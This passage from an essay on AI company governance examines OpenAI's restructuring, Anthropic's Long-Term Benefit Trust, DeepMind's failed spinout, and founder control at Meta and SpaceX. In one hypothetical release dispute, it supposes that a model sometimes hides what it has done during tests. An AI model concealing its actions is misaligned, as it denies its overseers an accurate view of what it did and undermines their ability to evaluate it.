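A hostile bid gave OpenAI's leaders another reason to want the nonprofit in control. In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. The board refused, but the offer made it harder to defend giving the charity a stake worth about $30 billion, the figure then reported in the press. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against takeovers.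 Such rights can protect managers from being replaced as well as protect a mission from investors.

SoftBank went ahead despite the change. It reportedly approved its remaining $22.5 billion days before OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). This suggests that investors cared more about removing the profit caps than about who appointed the directors. Sam Altman had promised "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" in a letter to staff that May, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. The attorneys general had limited the board's ability to give up control, much as Schelling would have recommended, but the board could still make concessions on profits.

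### Ownership and the right to choose directors

OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 that Microsoft supported the recapitalization, which replaced everyone's capped claims with ordinary stock.

| Holder | Before the recapitalization | At closing, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | Reportedly about 2%, and all profits above the caps | 26%, and a warrant for more shares |
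| Microsoft | A capped share of profits, equivalent to 32.5% before the latest funding rounds | About 27% |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | Capped shares of profits | 47% |

These percentages fall whenever OpenAI sells new stock. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If OpenAI received all of it on those terms, the new shares would be 13.1 percent of the company, and a 26 percent holder that bought none would fall to 22.6 percent. Amazon invested $15 billion of its $50 billion at first and made the rest conditional on OpenAI meeting certain requirements, which reportedly could include a stock-market listing.

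Dilution does not affect the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors, because that right belongs to a separate class of stock, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. A bidder who bought every ordinary share could not appoint any directors. The kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales described therefore can't succeed at OpenAI unless the Foundation agrees.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists other decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, including selling the company or its main assets, changing its public benefit, and altering its bylaws in ways that would specifically harm the Class N stock. The Foundation may also give up its Class N stock if its own board decides to.

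The Foundation can remove directors on its own, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. They can remove no more than a third of the board this way in any 12 months. With 26 percent of the shares, the Foundation could defeat such a vote if holders of about 10 percent of the other shares sided with it. With 22.6 percent, it would need about 14 percent of the others. Microsoft's stake alone would be more than enough. The Foundation would also choose the replacement for any director removed, so this power is more useful for getting rid of a troublesome director than for taking over the board.

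The overlap between the two boards is a greater threat to the Foundation's independence. When the restructuring closed, Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors was therefore largely the power of seven people to dismiss themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success together. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, and Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met that condition a month before the deadline. California's version of the condition refers to a "current" director, so a new appointee might not satisfy it if it is read strictly.

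The overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's has otherwise continued with the July appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Research on foundation-owned companies, most of them European, gives some reason for concern about this overlap. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites evidence that separation between a foundation's directors and the managers of its business helps prevent commercial motives from taking over. But it also cites evidence that these companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, which may require them to know the business closely.

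Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company first, their special rights mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The nonprofit would then entrench the company's management instead of supervising it.

### The power to stop a release

The Foundation has its most direct power over OpenAI's products through its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. California also required a contract that in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

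Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and must receive whatever the directors regularly receive. This makes it harder for executives to keep him uninformed, but he still learns only what they tell the board. When the committee became independent of management in September 2024, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All three were also on the company's board after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain objects that their duty to consider only the mission in safety matters doesn't explicitly extend to other subjects where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

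It also criticizes OpenAI for not publishing a board resolution that defines part of the committee's authority, and recommends full-time staff for the committee. The Foundation can provide them because the company must give it reasonable access to research, models and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever stopped a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025, he declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but the committee's part in that decision is not public.

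### The attorneys general as enforcers

Jennings and Bonta agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the new structure. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a charter amendment that weakens the Foundation's Class N rights. Bonta's office can hire experts to examine such a transaction at the Foundation's expense. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

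Attorneys general now supervise OpenAI more regularly than anyone did before, and they have no shares in the company. But they are agents too. They are elected, have many other cases, and may have to weigh a charity's mission against the interests of their state. California's agreement with OpenAI records the company's contribution to local jobs and tax revenue, and includes its promise to keep its headquarters in the state. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal had reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the restructuring failed, although OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. A company that can move has some bargaining power over a state, much like a researcher who can leave an employer.

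The attorneys general can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. They would probably find it easier to prove that OpenAI had missed a notice or a meeting than that the safety committee had approved a model for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain therefore recommends that the attorneys general insist on written records of the committee's reasons at the time of each important decision.

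### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce the charity's purpose himself. Delaware does not let donors sue a nonprofit's directors for breaching their duties, so he argued instead that his donations, about $38 million, had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached it and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit structure, had wanted control of it, and was now trying to hold back a competitor of xAI.

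In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict removed the most immediate legal threat to the new structure but did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Even a donor with enormous resources and a commercial motive to sue could not get a ruling on that question, which shows how much depends on the attorneys general.

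### What the charity gave up and what it gained

OpenAI argues that the nonprofit stayed in control and gained a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on making society more resilient to AI. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, and that in the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million.

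Critics reply that the charity sold its claim on the largest profits. Whether it got a fair price depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the old profit caps, so suppose they would have taken effect once total profits reached $1 trillion, with the nonprofit receiving 2 percent of profits below that point and all profits above it.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
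|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,020 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,020 billion | $1,300 billion |

On these assumptions, the charity does better with stock unless profits exceed about $1.3 trillion. The warrant would make up some of the difference at the top of the range, while dilution would reduce every figure in the right-hand column. The new terms are therefore much better for a charity that wants money to give away soon. But the caps were meant to spread the gains if a single company came to earn a large part of the world's income, and the new terms are worse for that purpose.

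*Not For Private Gain* also warns that the warrant could bias the safety committee toward speed, because it pays off only if OpenAI's share price rises steeply.

OpenAI's best defense is that investors might have withdrawn if it had kept the old structure. It might then have fallen behind rivals that no charity controls, and the nonprofit's right to profits above the cap would have been worthless. Hart and Zingales raised a similar dilemma about a clean company that would lose its market to a dirty competitor, but did not resolve it. The argument has force, but it can justify almost any concession. OpenAI's founding charter also anticipated it, promising that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and will assist it instead. The attorneys general made the company adopt the charter's principles, but this promise is not in its certificate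 of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding.

Some scholars think the nonprofit has too much power. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to sacrifice. The title refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board fought its corporate owner over political causes. If investors take the risk of losing profit this way seriously, they will pay less for shares or ask for more protection, and the guardian body will face further demands at the next funding round.

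### Rights used and rights untested

| Right | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation has used it, most recently for Vélez and Vince |
| Removing a director who wants to stay | No known use since the restructuring |
| Blocking a sale, a change of mission or new voting stock | No known dispute |
| Halting a release | No known use |
| Overruling the company about staff and resources | No known dispute |
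| Going to court over the agreements with the states | No known case |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. This overlooks Altman's dismissal in 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to impose their judgment and failed. The lack of known vetoes is also weak evidence that the control is illusory, for the reason Aghion and Tirole gave. But the appointments don't show independence either, because management had no apparent reason to oppose them.

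A stock-market listing could provide a better test. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but had not decided when to list, and Dina cites a Bloomberg report that it could list as soon as 2027. Once listed, OpenAI could raise money from many shareholders and would depend less on a few large ones. The Foundation could also sell shares to pay for its grants without losing its right to appoint directors. Before a listing, new investors may ask the Foundation to limit or give up that right. The Foundation's directors would have to decide, and most of them also sit on the board of the company raising the money.

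## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The OpenAI Foundation would lose money if it slowed the company it oversees. Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict by letting people with no financial stake choose directors. In 2023, it justified the design by pointing to externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but the general public can't. Anthropic thought AI might affect the public on an unprecedented scale, so it created the Trust, a stockholder with a duty to consider the public.

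Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. It revised the plan with corporate lawyers and law professors before creating the trust in 2023.

### What the trust can do

The trust holds all of Anthropic's Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. This power grew in stages, from one director out of five to two and then three. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The last stage would begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A commenter on his post noted that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the fundraising condition probably set the date.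 The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can stop company decisions only through the directors it elects, since it has no veto of its own and no vote on general matters.

The trust also has a right to advance notice of actions that could greatly change the company. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. These rules make it harder for executives to move Anthropic's most valuable property, or control of its votes, beyond the trust's reach. Under the 2024 charter, the trust received five days' notice before a sale of stock carrying half or more of the votes. That might be long enough to replace directors who supported a sale, but it is very little time to study a complicated one. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold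 of 2 percent, though he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company.

### The trustees and their directors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When Richard Fontaine joined the trust, Anthropic said that trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic".

| Trustee | Background | Dates |
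|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of the global health charity Evidence Action | From 2023; had left by October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US | From 2023; had left by October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
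| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

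Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one of the five seats was still vacant when Stubbs joined.

The trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. It then elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025 and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not announce who had chosen him, but loops infers that the trust did, because other stockholders had elected the remaining directors.

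Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust four of the seven directors. It lost that majority when Kreps resigned about a month later, and his seat was still empty in early October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the directors elected by the trust as a majority of the board's "authorized members". This is accurate because the term includes empty seats, even though they carry no vote.

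The trust has also been slow to fill its own vacancies. Matheny and Christiano had both left by April 2024, and the first new trustee arrived more than a year later. Suitable people may be hard to find, since they must know a lot about AI or public affairs and be willing to hold no stake in Anthropic. But the trust loses influence whenever it leaves a board seat empty.

With all four seats filled, the directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive, refuse a budget, or require the board's approval for each major release, but they would have to be unanimous if the other three directors opposed them. If each of the four had an independent 80 percent chance of backing a controversial decision, all four would back it only 41 percent of the time. The trustees can't tell these directors how to vote, because directors must use their own judgment on behalf of the company, but the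 trustees can remove a director whose judgment they no longer trust.

### Whether stockholders can overrule it

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not give the percentages. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that outsiders therefore could not know whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, though he did not claim to have shown that it was powerless. He objected that Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety before profit, while keeping private the terms that would decide whether the trust could oppose stockholders.

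The charter he obtained soon afterward reassured him slightly. Changing the trust's stock rights required approval from a high share of stockholder votes and at least 75 percent of the board. On a five-member board, that meant four directors, so two directors loyal to the trust could block a change. A seven-member board would need six votes.

But the charter did not settle the question, because the trust also operates under a trust agreement that Anthropic had not published. Stein-Perlman had worried about a clause that let the company and certain long-standing stockholders enforce this agreement. An independent source told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. Because the trust has no named beneficiaries, someone else must be able to sue careless trustees. Those who can sue include the company and its investors, whose reasons for suing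 may differ from those of a member of the public.

The charter as amended in September 2026 still had no clause letting other stockholders override the trust, and loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic finally published that agreement with its prospectus in October. Anthropic has also promised an annual account of its progress, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with commentary from the trust. This gives the trustees a regular opportunity to criticize the company in public.

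Stein-Perlman had been concerned that stockholders in general might overrule the trust, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the threat comes from the founders and employees together. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, those matters presumably include the trust's powers. Anthropic's employees would then start from a stronger position than OpenAI's, who had no formal vote when they defeated their board in 2023.

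Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor. A researcher who moves to a rival in protest gives up her vote, leaving the decision to colleagues who were content to stay. Hirschman described the same problem in organizations generally, where the departure of dissatisfied members weakens the pressure for change from within.

The directors appointed by the trust probably helped make the founders so powerful. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve the founders' special share. Under Delaware law, a board must approve a charter change before stockholders vote on it. The trust's appointees held half of the occupied seats and the chief executive had an obvious conflict of interest, so at least one appointee presumably voted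 in favor. The appointees may have judged that founders committed to the mission would protect it better than public investors would.

Under a supermajority rule, investors would find it hard to override the trust without the founders' votes. Suppose, for illustration, that an override took 75 percent of the general vote. Investors could not reach that threshold without the founders, who have 50.1 percent, while the founders would need about half of the remaining votes. At a threshold of 85 percent, the founders would need about 70 percent of the remainder. The trust would be safe from investors as long as the founders supported it, but it would have much less protection if the founders wanted to override it.

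Anthropic argues that an override is needed because few people get an experimental design right the first time. Without one, a self-selecting group of trustees that became careless or came under one faction's influence could control most of the board indefinitely. Trustees who had done badly would be the least likely to agree to reform. Anthropic expected to make most changes with the trustees' consent, and it designed the required supermajorities to rise as the trust gained power, since by then there would be less to correct and more at stake.

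The need to fix a bad design is a good reason to allow amendments, but stockholders will be most tempted to override the trust when it has blocked something profitable. A waiting period of, say, one year would still let them fix the design, but would prevent them from using an override to force through a release planned for the next month.

Anthropic has also planned for the special shares to disappear. Once the founders' share is gone, the company will have a staggered board, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that if someone not bound by the mission gained control of the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That would be a much weaker protection, because few people can sue to enforce them.

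### Losing control without an amendment

The trust could keep all its legal rights and still have little influence. One reason is that it depends on management for information. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and another executive decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to send the supporting reports to the board and the trust before going ahead. Trustees therefore received evidence prepared by people who work for the chief executive. Aghion and Tirole's model of information and authority suggests that the trustees would defer to those people, but this is an inference and not something the policy shows.

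The trustees' lack of AI research expertise makes deference more likely. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. None of the four trustees in October 2026 was an AI researcher. Christiano, who was one, left in 2024. Still, Stubbs has led large scientific projects and advises the US government on defense technology as a member of the scientific group JASON, so he should be able to recognize weak evidence even in an unfamiliar field. Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has useful experience running a company that must prove its drugs safe before selling them, but drug trials follow far more settled rules than AI testing does.

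Another danger is that trustees come from too narrow a circle, though this criticism fits the original group better than the present one. Three of the first five ran charities focused on global health or effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and Christiano worked on AI safety. Many people at Anthropic had similar interests. The later trustees come from national security, law, economics and physics. But Anthropic says that it chose the first group and is consulted about new members, which gives it a chance to discourage candidates it finds awkward, although it is not known whether it has ever done so.

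Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning shares. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. A rule against taking a job at Anthropic for several years after leaving the trust would remove that incentive.

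Directors may also hesitate to use a power that could wreck the company. No document shows this, but an example illustrates the incentive. Suppose the trust's directors think that delaying a dangerous model is worth 10 to the mission, and that they would have to fire the chief executive to get the delay. If most of the staff then left, the mission would lose 40. The directors should act only if they think the chance of a mass exit is below 25 percent, so the chief executive can deter them by convincing them that it is higher.

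Trustees have a reason to protect Anthropic's business even though they own no shares in it. Anthropic has argued that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that it needs commercial success to pay for them. Trustees who accept this argument will see damage to the business as damage to the mission.

Staff loyalty to the founders is likewise an inference, though the founders did leave OpenAI as a group. Anthropic's employees might not react as OpenAI's did. Many joined because of the company's reputation for caution, and they might side with directors who asked for more caution.

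### A dispute over a release

Suppose the trust has filled its fourth board seat, and Anthropic has finished a new model. The company's safety researchers find that the model sometimes hides what it has done during tests. The trust's four directors want three more months of testing. The chief executive refuses because a competitor is about to release something similar, and the other two directors agree with him.

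The board votes four to three for the delay. If the fourth seat were still empty, the vote would be three to three, and under the charter in force in early October the chief executive could break the tie in his own favor.

Once the resolution passes, the chief executive can ask the board to reconsider, argue his case to staff and stockholders, or resign. He can't lawfully release the model. If he threatens to release it anyway, the directors can put another executive in charge of releases, dismiss him, or ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for an order to stop him.

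The directors would be wise to try narrower measures, such as delaying a release, before trying to remove the chief executive. OpenAI's board needed hundreds of people to keep working under a new leader in 2023, whereas a board that only wants a delay needs the people who control the launch to do nothing. Anthropic's chief executive would keep his job, so employees would have less reason to revolt. The trust has no equivalent of the OpenAI safety committee's power to halt a release, so stopping one would depend on its directors staying united.

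The trustees can support the directors by replacing any who wavers. They could also have started the dispute. If the directors had approved the release against the trustees' judgment that it was reckless, the trustees could have removed them and elected others who might vote for a delay.

The founders have fewer immediate options than one might expect from their 50.1 percent of the general vote. They can defeat stockholder proposals and replace the three directors that the trust doesn't elect, but those directors already side with the chief executive. They can't use the general vote to remove the trust's directors. Overruling the trust with the employees' help would probably take weeks to organize, and the model would stay unreleased during that time. The founders would also have to agree how to vote their special share. If they couldn't agree, the chief executive would still control some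 votes. Rijo reports that two charities have given him irrevocable authority to vote their Anthropic shares.

Investors could sue, but probably wouldn't win. Delaware law protects directors of a public benefit corporation who make an informed and disinterested decision about how to balance its aims, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A three-month delay in response to worrying test results would easily qualify for this protection. A falling share price might put more pressure on the directors than a lawsuit would, because it would reduce the wealth of the employees whose support they need.

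Suppliers have no vote on the model's release, but a delay could affect their contracts with Anthropic. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. The published contract omits the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a three-month delay would cause Anthropic to miss them. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but the rate is 13 percent on notes issued while Anthropic is in what the agreement calls a breach period. The higher rate would add $200 million a year in interest on $5 billion of new notes, although delaying a model would not necessarily be a breach.

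Anthropic could afford a short delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Losing three months of sales from one model would hardly threaten the company. A delay of a year or more would be harder to afford, because Anthropic would have to keep paying for capacity it had expected to fund with sales of new models. The directors' bargaining position would therefore weaken the longer they held out.

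Google or Amazon could also offer jobs to Anthropic's staff, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's in 2023. Both would have a lot to lose. Google's 13.4 percent of Anthropic would be worth about $200 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, and a mass exit would destroy much of that. But if Google thought the staff were leaving anyway, it would rather hire them than see them go to OpenAI, and its offer would make leaving easier.

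The staff would then probably decide the outcome. They would know more about this dispute than OpenAI's employees knew about theirs, because the evidence would come from their own colleagues' tests rather than a secret memo about the chief executive's honesty. If the safety researchers publicly supported the delay, Anthropic's chief executive would find it hard to claim that the company would fall apart over it. If they were divided, or thought one month was enough, the directors would have to ask whether they had misjudged the danger as well as whether they could win. A founder could also change the result by siding with the directors, since employees would no longer have to choose between the founders and the trust they created.

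## When formal owners prevail over managers and staff

OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because the people they needed could leave together. Owners have done better elsewhere. Google refused to let DeepMind become independent, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can outvote everyone else at their companies, and a Danish foundation replaced most of the board of the drug maker Novo Nordisk in less than a month.

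### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014, after Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms, according to *DeepMind and Google*. DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity. The two companies had also signed an agreement that put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board.

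The founders soon wanted more than this. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, and they spent years negotiating for a new legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Parmy Olson, who wrote that story, describes one version in her book *Supremacy* (2024), which the founders called a "global interest company" and expected Google to keep funding.

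Hassabis and Suleyman also persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion toward a spinout, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let DeepMind leave. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) takes this account from Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer. Google called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

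Google could refuse because it owned all of DeepMind's shares, and with them the code, the patents and the right to decide whether any of it could leave. DeepMind also needed Google's money. In 2019 it had administrative expenses of £717 million and revenue of £266 million, nearly all from other Alphabet companies. Alphabet wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year. Hoffman's $1 billion, then worth about £780 million, would have covered little more than a year of those expenses.

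DeepMind's founders could in theory have threatened to leave with their researchers, but they had no equivalent of Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. The researchers used Google's computers, so the company best able to support them after a walkout was Google itself.

Google still expanded Hassabis's role in April 2023, when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put him in charge of both. The combined organization was much larger than DeepMind and much closer to Google's products. In August 2026 he gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, is a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)).

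*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But DeepMind has no independent legal rights, so it has that autonomy only as long as Google allows it.

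Google still lost people after it prevailed. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. London staff had begun a union drive in May, and Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily. Google also missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including rivals' offers, frustration at falling behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to list. DeepMind's loss of independence was probably a minor reason. The departures did not cripple Google, which has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest models available to the public.

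Jeff Dean gained some of the freedom that DeepMind's founders had failed to negotiate when he left that August. His new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, and Dean told the New York Times that it might make decisions against its purely financial interests. Google is an investor and will supply the company's computing power. Google could be generous because Dean's group was not asking to take Gemini with them.

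### Founders who cannot be outvoted

At Meta and SpaceX, the person with most of the votes also runs the company, so managers and staff have no separate controlling owner to defeat. The people with reason to object are minority shareholders, employees and the public.

Zuckerberg owns about 13.4 percent of Meta but has 60.6 percent of its votes, enough to elect every director by himself (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). Minority shareholders regularly ask for this to end. One proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, would move the company to one vote per share within about seven years. Meta's board opposed a similar proposal in its *Proxy Statement* (2026), arguing that the present structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. It also opposed a proposal to publish voting results separately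 for each class of shares, which would have shown how ordinary investors voted.

A rough estimate of how Meta's other shareholders voted is still possible. Meta (2026) reported that about 1.76 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, were represented at its annual meeting in May. These carried 92 percent of all votes, so Zuckerberg's 61 percent of the total came to about 66 percent of the votes present. A proposal he opposes can therefore get at most about 34 percent. A proposal on data protection and AI chatbots got 21.3 percent, according to *Meta AGM Results*, by the newsletter corpgov. If he voted against it, more than 60 percent of the other votes were in favor.

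In 2026 Zuckerberg had to bargain with his own board. California was considering a wealth tax that might cost him an estimated $12 billion (Gioino (2026), *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). His Class B shares lose their extra votes when he sells them, so selling enough to pay the tax could have cut his voting power to about 53 percent. In July he raised the problem with Meta's lead independent director, and his lawyers later asked for a pay package like those other founders had recently received. On September 9 he told directors that he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale on September 13 and warned that employees would notice. He and the board agreed on terms on September 14 (Dina (2026), *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*).

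Under the deal, every shareholder will receive one non-voting Class C share in January 2027 for each share they own. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his immediately and the rest at 2.5 percent a quarter while he runs the company. He promised to live in California, or wherever Meta is based, for eight years if he remains in charge.

A committee of directors whom Zuckerberg could replace negotiated with him for more than two months and at one point discussed resigning. They had some leverage because courts scrutinize a deal more closely if it gives a controlling shareholder a special benefit without independent directors' approval. Resigning together would also have been a public accusation. The committee secured the promise about his residence and a gradual release of the shares, while Zuckerberg got a way to raise money without losing votes.

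Meta says Zuckerberg's tax bill was only one reason for the new shares. It spent heavily on AI in 2026, and its free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter. It can now pay staff and raise capital with stock that doesn't dilute his control. But Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost his majority. The tax alone would not have ended his majority either.

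The new shares also weaken the financial restraint on Zuckerberg. If the 2.5 percent refers to his whole holding of Class C shares, the last of them will become available to sell after eight years. Selling them all would halve his stake to 6.7 percent without reducing his share of the votes. Suppose he wants a project that would lose Meta $1 billion but is worth $100 million to him. With 13.4 percent of the company, he should refuse because he would bear $134 million of the loss, but with 6.7 percent he would bear only $67 million and go ahead.

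Musk's position at SpaceX is even stronger, because its directors can't dismiss him. Wang and Binnie of Reuters note that boards of companies with dual-class shares usually keep the formal right to dismiss a chief executive, even if the founder can then replace the directors.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026) argues that investors should worry about how Musk will divide SpaceX's value between himself and them, even if they think he will make the company worth more than anyone else could. It argues that SpaceX's charter and its incorporation in Texas together leave him very free to decide. Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its stock before they can sue on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion.

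Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI, in a deal that press reports in February 2026 said valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Someone in that position can gain if the buyer pays too much. In a hypothetical cash deal, a person who owns 50 percent of the company being sold and 40 percent of the buyer gains $5 billion as a seller and loses $4 billion as an owner of the buyer if the buyer overpays by $10 billion. The buyer's other shareholders lose $6 billion. Nothing public shows that SpaceX overpaid, but its other shareholders had little power to stop the deal if it did.

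A founder with voting control can still be forced out when the company needs money. Adam Neumann controlled most of the votes at the office-space company WeWork when its plans to go public collapsed in September 2019. WeWork was running short of cash, and SoftBank, its largest investor, wanted him out. Neumann reportedly voted for his own removal as chief executive.

### Whether founder control should expire

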